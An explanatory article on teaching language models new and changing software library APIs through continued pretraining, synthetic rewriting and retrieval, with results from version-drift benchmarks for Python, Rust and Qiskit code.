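# Continued pretraining of language models on new code libraries, and its limits as the libraries change

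## How a language model comes to know a software library

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Its developers train it on a large body of text that includes a great deal of source code, which is why current models can write working programs. Most programs use libraries, which are shared collections of ready-made code for purposes such as reading data files or drawing charts. A model's knowledge of a library depends on what its training text contained about it, and libraries keep changing after training ends. One way to add the missing knowledge is continued pretraining, in which developers train an already trained model further on new raw text or code. Researchers call this continual pretraining when they repeat it as new data arrive.

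### Libraries, releases and broken calls

A library's application programming interface, or API, is the set of functions, classes and parameters it offers for other programs to rely on. Researchers also call a single function "an API". A function's signature consists of its name and its parameters, with their order, types and default values. The signature is only part of what a programmer needs. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for testing models on functions they have not learned. It treats usage examples, a description of the function's behaviour and the code that implements it as separate kinds of knowledge, any of which a model may have or lack.

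Maintainers publish a library in numbered releases. The convention in SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* gives each version three numbers, as in 2.4.1. The last number goes up for bug fixes, the middle one for additions that leave existing programs working, and the first for breaking changes, which are incompatible with programs written for the earlier API. Before maintainers remove a function or parameter, they deprecate it, which means they mark it for removal while it still works. Researchers call such a function a deprecated API.

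An invented Python library called gauge illustrates the effect of such a change. The library loads measurements from text files, and in version 1 the parameter `sep` sets the character that separates the columns. In version 2, the maintainers rename `sep` to `delimiter`.

```python
# gauge 1.0
def load_readings(path, sep=","): ...

load_readings("june.csv", sep=";")         # works

# gauge 2.0
def load_readings(path, delimiter=","): ...

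load_readings("june.csv", sep=";")         # TypeError
load_readings("june.csv", delimiter=";")   # works
```

The old call fails because Python raises a TypeError at run time when a call names a parameter that the function lacks, according to CodeQL's *Wrong name for an argument in a call*. (CodeQL is a tool that searches source code for such errors before anyone runs it.) Old calls that pass the semicolon by position, such as `load_readings("june.csv", ";")`, work in both versions, and so do calls that accept the default. A model whose knowledge stops at version 1 would therefore write a mixture of working and failing code for version 2, and the proportion would depend on habits of style unrelated to the library.

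A change can also cause wrong results without raising an error. If version 2 had kept the name `sep` but changed its default from a comma to a semicolon, every old call would still run, but some would return badly split columns. The maintainers of NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays, consider a possible incorrect result worse than an error or even a crash (Gommers, 2018, *NEP 23 — Backwards compatibility and deprecation policy*).

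The same document records a real renaming in NumPy's `histogram` function. Version 1.6.0 introduced the parameter `density` to replace `normed`, but `normed` began to produce deprecation warnings only in version 1.15.0, so in between programmers could use either one without seeing a warning. NumPy's policy also allows a deprecated feature to be removed in a minor release once at least two releases or a year have passed, whereas SemVer reserves removals for major releases. The version number alone therefore doesn't show whether an old call still works. Gommers observes that most users do not notice deprecation warnings and that some wait more than one or two years before upgrading, so a model that writes code for the public has to serve users of both old and new versions.

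### The next-token loss

Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words and code. During pretraining the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so as to lower a quantity called the loss. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of methods for updating language models, give the standard form:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

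Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to that token given all the tokens before it. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the tokens that actually come next.

What a model learns about a library from next-token prediction depends on the kind of text. On the source code of gauge 2.0, the model is trained to predict `delimiter` after `def load_readings(path,` and then each token of the function's body, much of which concerns inner workings that a caller can ignore. A documentation page teaches more about meaning, because after the word `delimiter` the model has to predict a phrase such as "the character that separates the columns". A program that uses gauge gives the practice closest to what a user will later need. The model has to predict `delimiter` after an opening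 such as `load_readings("june.csv",`, as well as the import line above it and the code that uses the result. Training on a definition may not help the model write calls, and seeing a fact once is seldom enough for the model to be able to use it.

The formula also has no term for whether a program runs, so a model can have a very low loss on a library's text and still get the parameter names wrong. Suppose the model gives `delimiter` a probability of 0.05 at the decisive position, which contributes about 3.0 to the sum (using natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 0.9, the contribution falls to about 0.1. In a file of 2,000 tokens, this change lowers the average loss by only about 0.0014, but it decides whether the call works.

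The formula also has no term for dates. Suppose the training text contains 900 calls that use `sep` and 100 that use `delimiter`, with nothing around them to reveal the version. The loss is then lowest when the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to `sep` and 0.1 to `delimiter`, so the obsolete name remains more likely because it appears more often. If the surrounding text states a version, the model can in principle learn which name goes with which version, but many programs don't state one.

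### Pretraining, later training and the prompt

Information about an API can reach a language model at three points. The first is the original pretraining, which sets all the weights. The model learns the most about popular libraries at this stage because people have written the most about them. The training text is fixed once pretraining ends, and the survey by Chen and colleagues describes repeating pretraining on updated data as too expensive to do often.

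Training can also continue afterwards, in several forms. Continued pretraining uses the loss given above on new text, such as the source code and manual of gauge 2.0. Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of a task and its solution, such as a request to load a file with semicolons and the line of code that does so. The loss is usually $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the task and $y$ the solution, averaged over the pairs. It does not include predictions of the task's wording. Few such pairs exist for a library that few people have used, so researchers often have a model write them. This synthetic data can contain that model's mistakes about the library.

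The developer also chooses how many weights to train. Full training adjusts all of them. A LoRA adapter is a small set of additional weights that the developer trains while the original weights stay fixed. To a weight matrix $W$ in the model, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, giving $W + BA$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million weights, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072, or 0.8 per cent as many. Developers can use adapters for both continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. While it is attached, it affects every prediction, including those for tasks unrelated to the library, even though the original weights are unchanged.

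That side effect is an example of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill when a model trains on new data. Replay means mixing earlier or general training data into the new data to limit that loss.

The last way for a model to get information about a library is through the prompt, the text it receives with each request. Retrieval means finding relevant documentation or code and adding it to the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. With the manual page for `load_readings` in the prompt, the model computes the probability of `delimiter` given that page as well as the task. Washio and Miyao (2022) argued for this approach early on in *Code Generation for Unknown Libraries via Reading API Documentations*. They reasoned that programmers look up unfamiliar functions, and that a model that could do the same would need only a new set of documents for each new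 library, with no further examples and no retraining.

When gauge 2.1 appears, someone who relies on retrieval replaces the stored pages, and the model uses the new ones on the next request. Someone who relies on training has to train the model again, because its weights will hold version 2.0 until then. With retrieval, however, the documents take up room in every prompt, the search may return the wrong page, and the model may misuse the right one. To separate the last two problems, experimenters use oracle documentation, a test condition in which they give the model the documentation for exactly the functions it needs, so that any remaining failures cannot come from the search.

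### The knowledge cutoff, and what lies beyond it

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the specification page for a model released on 1 September 2026, lists a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which it defines as the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Both are June 2026, so the model's knowledge was about two months behind at release. A newer model does not always have a later cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* also gives June 2026 for the model's successor, Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026.

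The limit of a model's knowledge is less sharp than a single cutoff date suggests. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguish the cutoff that a developer reports from an effective cutoff, which they define for each source of text as the date of the version that best matches the model's knowledge. The two can differ because a new crawl of the web still picks up many old pages, and because the filters that remove duplicates miss copies that differ slightly. Cheng and colleagues studied encyclopedia and newspaper articles, but the same mechanism plausibly affects libraries more strongly. If gauge 2.0 came out a month before the cutoff, the training text might contain its release notes and a handful of programs, alongside years of programs written for version 1.

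An unseen library is one that is absent from a model's training data, which can happen in two ways. A newly released public library is absent because its code did not exist when the developer gathered the data. This problem is at least partly temporary, since the next model's crawl will include the library. Liu and colleagues therefore treat an API as new only relative to a particular model, and they rebuild their test tasks for each model they examine.

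A private library, such as a company's internal code, may be ten years old and still be missing from a model's training data. Anthropic (2026), in its Transparency Hub, describes the training data of its recent models as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, synthetic data and some user data. Code that a company keeps on its own servers would enter such a mix only if someone supplied it, even if the training cutoff were later. Few programs call the library, since only the company's staff write them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, add that private libraries often reflect one organisation's abstractions and conventions, which a model cannot learn elsewhere.

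Researchers can seldom publish a company's code, so they test on substitutes. Zhang and colleagues chose ndonnx and numba-cuda, two public libraries that first appeared in 2024 and whose relevant versions were unlikely to be in the training data of the models they studied. These substitutes are reasonable but imperfect, because functions such as `ndonnx.where` and `ndonnx.asarray` share their names with NumPy functions that appear thousands of times in any code model's training data. The functions in a company's internal billing system may have no such familiar counterparts.

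### Measuring whether the code works

Two correct programs can look entirely different, so comparing a model's output with a model answer word by word is a poor test. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, count a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, short checks that run the code and inspect what it returns. Their measure, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of $k$ generated programs passes. For a task on which $c$ of $n$ generated programs are correct, it is

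$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ programs that contain no correct one.

Suppose a model writes three programs for loading the semicolon file, one with `delimiter` and two with `sep`. On a machine with gauge 2.0, one of the three passes. Pass@1 is then 1/3, pass@2 is 2/3, and pass@3 is 1, since all three include the one that passes. On a machine with gauge 1.0, the same programs score 2/3, 1 and 1. A pass@k figure for a library therefore means little without the library version used in the tests. A high $k$ also overstates the model's usefulness to someone who accepts the first suggestion, because benefiting from more attempts requires tests or a patient reader to pick out the program that works.

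A program can pass the tests without using the library. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can sometimes solve a task by writing the needed function itself in ordinary code. Liu and colleagues guard against this with a monitor that checks whether the program called the library's function.

With these measures, researchers can test the central question of whether training can make a model use a library correctly without its documentation, and how long the result stays correct. Testing the first part requires tasks that the model did not see in training and a prompt without the documentation. On the second part, a model's answers can become outdated even if it forgets nothing. SemVer forbids changes to a version after its release, so what a model learns about gauge 1.0 stays true of gauge 1.0, but the user may have a different version installed. *Learning from Execution* (2026), a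 paper on code generation for private libraries, describes training as often impractical for such libraries because examples are few and the APIs keep changing. Synthetic data may ease the shortage of examples, but it cannot teach a model about a release that the maintainers have not yet written.

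## What theory says about turning a training text into usable knowledge

A language model can learn to reproduce a text word for word and still fail to answer a question about it. Researchers call the first ability storage, or memorisation, and the second extraction. Extraction is the ability that matters for a software library. Users of gauge describe a task and need the model to produce the right call, rather than asking it to continue the library's source file.

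### Storage and extraction

When a model trained on ordinary data names Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, it is hard to tell whether it extracted the fact from a biography or saw the same question answered on the web. In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, a series of controlled experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people. Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a city of work. The researchers drew all but the city of work at random so that no model could guess them. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small model, built like OpenAI's early GPT-2, from scratch on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and asked it about the other half.

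When the training text had one biography per person, the model predicted the start of each fact in that text with over 99 per cent accuracy but answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions about the held-out people correctly. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes over the data, did no better, and no fine-tuning setting helped much. The exception was the birth date, which always came directly after the person's name. The model got it right 33 per cent of the time.

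To find the cause, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's internal state at successive points in a biography. The classifier for the employer was right about 2 per cent of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. The model had tied the employer to all the preceding sentences (born on this date, studied at that university) rather than to the person, and a question that contains only the person's name includes none of those sentences.

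Restating the facts in varied forms raised accuracy on the held-out people. It reached 41 per cent with five biographies per person that differed in wording but kept the facts in the same order, 70 per cent with five shuffled copies of the same sentences, and 96.6 per cent with five biographies that varied both wording and order. In the last case, the classifiers could recover all six facts immediately after the name. Putting the questions about half of the people into the original training text, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, also helped. Accuracy on the other half then reached 86.6 per cent, even with one biography per person.

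A library's source code resembles the single biography. `load_readings` is defined in one file, always after the same lines, and a model might memorise that file without being able to produce `delimiter` when asked to load a file with semicolons. Popular libraries avoid this problem because their users write tutorials, questions and programs that use the same parameter in many different settings. A new library has few such texts. However, when Allen-Zhu and Li included varied biographies for only some of the people, accuracy also rose for the people who had just one. A pretrained model has already seen thousands of libraries both defined and used, so it may benefit in the same way when it learns a new one.

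### Whether the model has room

If a trained model still cannot use a library, one possible explanation is that its weights have no space left. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.3, measured how much space there is. They counted knowledge in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A fact with $D$ equally likely values takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and one invented person's facts take about 47.6 bits. For a model with $P$ weights trained on $N$ people, they defined the capacity ratio as

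$$R = \frac{N \log_2 \dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N \log_2 \dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of possible names, $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of facts about a person, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's remaining losses on the names and the facts. A model that recalls every fact with certainty has $p_2 = 0$ and is counted as storing all 47.6 bits per person. The second term is zero for a model that guesses uniformly at random, because then $p_2 = \ln S_0$.

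Models of 1 million to 500 million weights stored at most about 2 bits of knowledge per weight when training presented each fact 1,000 times, whether or not the wording varied, and about 1 bit per weight when it presented each fact 100 times. Rewriting the training biographies many times used almost no extra capacity. By extrapolation, a model with 7 billion weights can hold about 14 billion bits.

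A library takes up very little of the model's capacity. Suppose the library has 5,000 functions and each takes 200 bits to specify. Picking one word out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, so 200 bits are enough for about twenty such choices, which is a reasonable number for a function's name, parameters and defaults. The whole library then takes 5,000 × 200 = 1,000,000 bits, or one part in 14,000 of the model's capacity.

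The 2-bit constant is open to dispute, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) had models memorise random data and estimated their capacity at about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits for another family of models, but even that would leave room for more than 5,000 such libraries. Even a LoRA adapter is probably big enough. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives a lower bound of about 2 bits per adapter weight on one pretrained model. At that rate, rank-16 adapters on just four 4,096 by 4,096 matrices would hold the million bits, and a model with 7 billion weights has the equivalent of about 400 such matrices.

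These calculations are optimistic about continued pretraining in one respect, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models started empty, while a pretrained model's weights already encode a great deal that new training can disturb. The need for repetition is a more serious constraint, because a reference manual may describe a function only once. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were worthless filler, a model trained on each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the filler. Putting a special marker in front of every useful text reduced the loss from a factor of twenty to a factor of two. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a similar pattern in real pretraining, where how often a fact occurred in the training data strongly predicted whether the open model OLMo could recall it.

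### EntiGraph: writing the missing restatements

If a small body of text states each fact too few times for a model to learn it, another model can write more text about the same facts. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. A manual with 260 tokens on each of 5,000 functions would be the same size. The paper's method, EntiGraph, first has GPT-4 list a document's entities, which are its important people, things and concepts, such as fluoride and enamel in an article about American dentistry. It then gives GPT-4 the document again and prompts it to explain how two or three of those entities are related in that document. For the manual of gauge, one such prompt might concern `load_readings`, `delimiter` and the header row.

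Repeating this over many pairs and triples produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the length of the source. The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, for two passes over the synthetic text, mixing in some general web text as replay. They tested the model on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the articles and books.

| Model and condition | Correct answers |
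|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no further training | 39.49% |
| Trained on the original texts | 38.15% |
| Trained on the EntiGraph texts | 56.22% |
| No further training, with retrieval | 60.35% |
| Trained on the EntiGraph texts, with retrieval | 62.60% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. Training on the original texts made the model slightly worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that the narrow material may have harmed its general command of English, and that the texts expressed each fact in too few ways. With EntiGraph, accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, so each doubling of the text added about the same number of percentage points. Accuracy rose much more slowly with plain paraphrases of the articles, and the researchers stopped producing them at 38 million tokens. EntiGraph training improved accuracy by about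 80 per cent as much as retrieval did, in a test where the search found the right article for nearly every question.

When Yang and colleagues generated the text with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a far weaker writer than GPT-4, accuracy climbed at the same rate from a lower starting point. This suggests that the smaller model had not simply absorbed GPT-4's abilities. They also checked 150 synthetic sentences by hand and found that nearly all those making an objective claim were true to the source. However, stories and magazine articles are easy to write about correctly, and they expect more false claims on harder material. A wrong default value in a generated tutorial would be one such error.

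It is not obvious why rewriting should help at all, given that it adds no facts. Yang and colleagues offer a mathematical model in which the source is a network of $V$ entities, and the text states the relation from any one entity to any other with probability $p = \lambda/V$. The language model knows exactly those relations it has trained on. At each step, the generator picks two entities at random and looks for a chain of stated relations leading from one to the other. If it finds a chain, it writes out how the starting entity relates to everything along it, and the language model memorises the result. For a large network, the share of all relations that the model knows after $t$ steps is approximately

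$$\text{Acc}(t) = p + C\left(1 - \sum_{k} \mu(k)\,(1 - a_k)^t\right)$$

$C$ depends on how many pairs of entities are connected by some chain. The formula sorts those pairs into groups, where $\mu(k)$ is the share of pairs in group $k$ and $a_k$ is the rate at which the steps make them known. Pairs that lie on many chains become known earlier than the others, and summing over the groups gives a curve that rises linearly, then logarithmically in $t$, and then flattens at a height that depends on the source. If the text states two relations per entity on average ($\lambda = 2$), $C$ is about 0.63, so more than a third of all pairs remain unknown however long the rewriting goes on. Similarly, rewriting a library's documentation would not reveal behaviour that the documentation neither states nor implies.

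The formula fits the measured accuracies closely, but this only modestly supports the mechanism, because a sum of exponentials with adjustable rates can fit almost any curve that rises and levels off. Later results also suggest that the network of entities matters less than variety. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same collection using seven fixed prompts, which included requests for a case study, a discussion between two readers and a teacher's explanation. They reached 57.03 per cent with the same number of tokens and a much cheaper generator.

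Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, compared EntiGraph with three other methods on up to 700 million tokens, and all four levelled off below retrieval. Accuracy rose again when they mixed generated documents half and half with generated questions and explained answers, reaching 67.0 per cent, a relative improvement of 2.6 per cent over retrieval. This is consistent with the invented biographies, where questions in the training text helped the model extract facts about other people. Larger models also needed less text. Han and colleagues estimate that a model with 14 billion weights would match retrieval after training on text 102 times the length of the source, while one with 1.7 billion would need 813 times the length.

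### Replacing a fact

None of those articles and books has a second edition that contradicts the first, but libraries do. The earlier example, in which 900 calls with `sep` left `delimiter` a probability of only 10 per cent, is one case of a simple frequency model. For $o$ old calls and $n$ new ones in otherwise identical surroundings, a language model that gives the new form probability $q$ has an average loss of

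$$-\frac{o \ln(1-q) + n \ln q}{o+n}$$

which is lowest at $q = n/(o+n)$. To raise `delimiter` from 10 to 90 per cent, the text would need 8,100 new calls instead of 100. A function that is wholly new has no old calls to outweigh, so in this model even a handful of examples takes it to 100 per cent. With a version label on every call, the new form has no competitor among the calls for gauge 2.0.

Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested something close to this by training models from scratch on mathematical problems that appeared with both right and wrong answers. When the wrong answers followed one consistent rule and were as common as the right ones, the right answer received about half of the probability in nearly every set-up, in models of up to 3 billion weights. When the false rule had a majority of 60 to 40, the model gave the false answer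 the higher probability in 72 per cent of comparisons, and at 80 to 20 it did so in 90 per cent. The right answer gained some advantage only when the errors were random, receiving 59 per cent of the probability at equal frequency in a model of 86 million weights. An outdated parameter name is a consistent error, so next-token training probably does little to weed it out. The models were small and the problems artificial, and Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial systems.

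Labels help, but by less than the simple model implies. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) trained Google's T5 model on news from 2010 to 2018, with and without the year at the start of each text. The test questions had answers that change over time, such as which club a footballer plays for. Adding the year raised the model's score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 28.1 to 29.6 out of 100. For a code library, the equivalent label would be a release number at the top of every training file.

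The frequency model differs from practice in several ways. Many coding tools take the most probable token at each step, so a new form with a probability of 10 per cent never appears. The surrounding code is also seldom identical, and other functions from version 2 can indicate the version even if the program doesn't name it. Some texts also influence a model more than others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that models trained on conflicting texts learn faster from formal, correctly spelled ones, which may favour official documentation over forum posts.

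The order of training also matters. The formula assumes that old and new calls are mixed together, but in continued pretraining the new ones come last and the old ones return only through replay. The developer can therefore make the model favor the new form well beyond its share of all the training text, at the risk of forgetting. Facts that contradict what a model already knows are also hard to teach. In *KARLA* (2026), models needed hundreds of update steps to absorb revised facts, even when they trained directly on the revisions. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-2 was taught between 10 and 1,000 facts that contradicted what it knew. It learned them poorly, and the more of them there were, the more of its other knowledge it lost. Both experiments aimed to replace the old fact, which would be a mistake with a library, since `sep` is still correct for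 everyone running gauge 1.0.

Models also do not always follow the prompt when it contradicts their training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models with prompts that contradicted facts from their training. The more often a subject had occurred in training, the more the models tended to give the memorised answer, although the effect varied between model families. If the same holds for code, outdated calls to very popular functions would be the hardest to correct through the prompt.

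### Recall and working code

The biography and book experiments test whether a model can recall a fact, but writing a program takes more than recall. If a program calls five functions and the model recalls each with the 96.6 per cent accuracy of the best biography result, it gets all five right only 84 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent. The calls must also be in a workable order, and each must return something the next can accept. Even a small error in a parameter name stops the program, while a reader can still use a nearly correct answer about a book. The multiple-choice format made recall itself easier by including the right answer among the options. The book experiments also contained no superseded facts, and Tang and colleagues list rapidly changing knowledge among the cases they have not tested.

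In other respects, code may be easier to learn than a biography. An invented person's name gives no clue to their birth date, but a programmer who has never seen gauge could guess roughly what `load_readings` does and that it takes a path. A pretrained model can make the same guess, so it needs to learn only where the library departs from convention. Those departures are also where patterns learned from other libraries are most likely to lead it to write the wrong call.

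## What version benchmarks show about released models

Several benchmarks test whether a model writes code for the right version of a library. The researchers test models as released, without further training, so the results can show where a model's knowledge is out of date but not whether more training would correct it. The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 family, and Anthropic has released models such as Claude Fable 5.2, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

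### From matching text to running programs

*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models completed code with a deprecated API, and found rates of 25 to 38 per cent across eight Python libraries. *VersiCode* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) covered 2,207 versions of 300 libraries and tested whether models could write code for a stated version. Both studies relied mainly on comparing text. A deprecated call still works, so the first study's rates show how often models wrote code that would break later, not how often the code failed at the time.

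*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 handwritten problems about changes in 26 Python libraries. Each prompt states the required library version, and the benchmark runs the model's program against tests with that version installed. One problem requires a violin plot in version 0.13.0 of Seaborn, a library for drawing charts. GPT-4o mini set the plot's bandwidth with the parameter `bw`, which that version had deprecated in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, and its program failed the test.

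The library versions date from 2014 to 2023, mostly from the last three of those years. Misra and colleagues chose them because most of the models had probably seen them in training, so the task was to distinguish between familiar versions. The best models solved about half of the problems, with OpenAI's o1 at 51.2 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 50.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 48.8. All three are now several generations old. GPT-4.1 improved from 48.5 to 63.4 per cent when it could revise failed programs after seeing an error message. With retrieval it reached 58.5 per cent, although the search found only about half of the relevant documents.

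All the benchmark's problems concern changes, with no unchanged functions for comparison, so it is unclear how many failures came from version confusion and how many from ordinary mistakes. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) selects tasks even more strictly, dropping every task for which GPT-5.4's program ran correctly in both the old and the new version. This selection makes the test sharper, but the scores don't measure how often version errors occur in everyday programming.

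### Before and after the cutoff

*RustEvo²* (Liang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) compares API changes from before and after the knowledge cutoff. Rust is a programming language with a new release about every six weeks. The researchers counted at least 495 API changes over 15 releases from July 2023 to February 2025. (They give this period as 29 months, but the dates are about 19 months apart.) Their benchmark covers 588 changes, 380 in Rust's standard library and 208 in 15 other libraries. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the tasks, solutions and tests, and the researchers kept those that compiled and ran.

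Five models solved 56.1 per cent of the tasks on changes from before their cutoffs and 32.5 per cent of those on later changes. Given information about the relevant API, they solved 70.9 and 41.4 per cent. The gap grew, but it should have shrunk if missing knowledge were the only difference between the two groups of tasks. Liang and colleagues suggest that models make better use of documentation for functions they already partly know. The later tasks also involved different functions, so they may have been harder.

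Scores also depended on the kind of change. With the API information in the prompt, ten models averaged 65.8 per cent on functions that had newly become official, but only 38.0 per cent on functions whose behaviour had changed while the signature stayed the same. Those silent changes resemble the new default for `sep` in the gauge example. The best model in this study was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these scores are also out of date.

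### Stable and evolving functions

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) compares how models handle stable and evolving functions, which GitChameleon 2.0 does not. It covers 29 versions of three Python libraries: NumPy, SciPy (for scientific computing) and PyTorch (for machine learning). A function is stable if its signature was the same in every version, and evolving if the maintainers added, removed or changed it. The models had to fill in missing calls in real programs, name functions from their descriptions and write out full signatures from memory. The benchmark has about 124,000 items, and the 13 models tested answered without first reasoning in writing.

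| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 63.3 | 54.7 |

The figures are average scores out of 100. To rank the models, Cipollone and colleagues combined the stable score $S$ and the evolving score $E$ for each library and task into

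$$\text{mean}\left(\frac{2SE}{S+E}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{sd}(E) - \tfrac{1}{2}A$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the library's versions, and $A$ is the rate of answers that would have been right for a different version. GPT-5.4 came first with 86.0, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 85.1, because its scores varied less from version to version.

The gap in scores between stable and evolving functions widened towards the newest library versions. For GPT-5.1 on PyTorch, it grew from 7.5 points in the oldest version to 24.8 in the newest. Scores were higher with written reasoning, but the gap still grew from 5.2 to 21.7 points.

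The effect on everyday code may be smaller. When GPT-5.5 was given a description of the intended function and asked to fill in a missing PyTorch call, it named the right function in 90.4 per cent of stable cases and 89.0 per cent of evolving ones, a difference within the margin of error. The gap was much larger when it had to write out whole signatures, with 95.7 per cent correct in stable cases and 86.1 per cent in evolving ones. Most calls use only a few of a function's parameters, so a model can often write a working call without knowing the rest.

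Stating the library version in the prompt hardly improved accuracy. In the test with missing calls, the researchers added information to the prompt in steps. For gauge, the first prompt would contain only the surrounding code. The second would add a description with the function's name removed, such as "loads measurements from a text file", and the third would add the line `# requires: gauge==2.0`. The description raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. On evolving PyTorch functions, the version line changed accuracy by −0.1 to 1.6 points for three models, or by 1.7 to 2.8 points when the models could reason first.

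Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models benefit from documentation but not from a version number. That overstates what the description shows, because it contains no signature and mainly identifies which function the programmer wanted. The result for the version number is more informative, because it means that the models either had not learned which calls belong to which version or could not use that knowledge when given the number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also never used its web search tool on 16,444 PyTorch tasks, although each task stated the version.

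GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all did worse on evolving functions, especially in the newest versions, even though their cutoffs fall after every release in the benchmark. Among models whose cutoffs fell within the period, scores on evolving functions dropped by 4.8 points over the releases before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 points after it. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to the amount of code that programmers had written for each version by the time of training. This explanation fits the frequency model described earlier.

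Popularity could explain part of the pattern, though. Stable functions have existed throughout the period, while many evolving ones are recent additions that few programs use. The cutoff dates are also uncertain. Cipollone and colleagues give August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas the two studies discussed next give April and May 2025.

Both explanations imply that a brief appearance in the training text is not enough for a model to learn a release. A larger model may not help much, since the scores of three sizes of Qwen3.5 started at different levels but declined at almost the same rate. Training on many extra examples of the new version might work, but testing this requires training a model that way and comparing it with the original.

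### Three versions of Qiskit

Qiskit is a Python library for programming quantum computers, and IBM has also trained its own models for it. Rasyidi and Faiz (2026), in *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, tested 17 models on three Qiskit releases: v0.43 (April 2023), v1.3 (November 2024) and v2.0 (March 2025). For each version, each model wrote three programs for each of 50 tasks, with the version named in the prompt. The researchers then ran each model's 450 programs in all three versions, for a total of 1,350 runs per model.

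They arranged the results in a table called a drift matrix. The entry $D[s][t]$ is the share of programs written for version $s$ that pass when run in version $t$. The diagonal entries, where $s = t$, show how often a model produced working code for the version it was given. The other entries show how often the code also runs in older or newer versions. For example, a model that ignored the version and always wrote v2.0 code would have three nearly identical rows.

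The table below gives the diagonal for six of the models, with the number of deprecation warnings among their failures in all 1,350 runs.

| Model | v0.43 | v1.3 | v2.0 | Warnings among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.720 | 0.433 | 0.853 | 284 of 485 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 0.647 | 0.358 | 0.798 | 189 of 507 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.587 | 0.513 | 0.633 | 155 of 599 |
| GPT-5.4 (Codex CLI) | 0.673 | 0.253 | 0.820 | 303 of 630 |
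| Kimi K2 | 0.567 | 0.420 | 0.500 | 91 of 697 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.133 | 0.020 | 0.067 | 35 of 1,256 |

Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, had no output limit, while the other 16 models could write at most 1,024 tokens, so its results are not directly comparable with theirs.

All 17 models scored lowest on v1.3. Rasyidi and Faiz offer three possible reasons: v1.3 lies between an older and a newer style of programming, some models had seen little code for it, and naming the version in the prompt may not be enough to bring out the right style. The scoring is another likely reason, because they counted a program as a failure if it ran correctly but produced a deprecation warning, and v1.3 came out shortly before v2.0 removed many old features.

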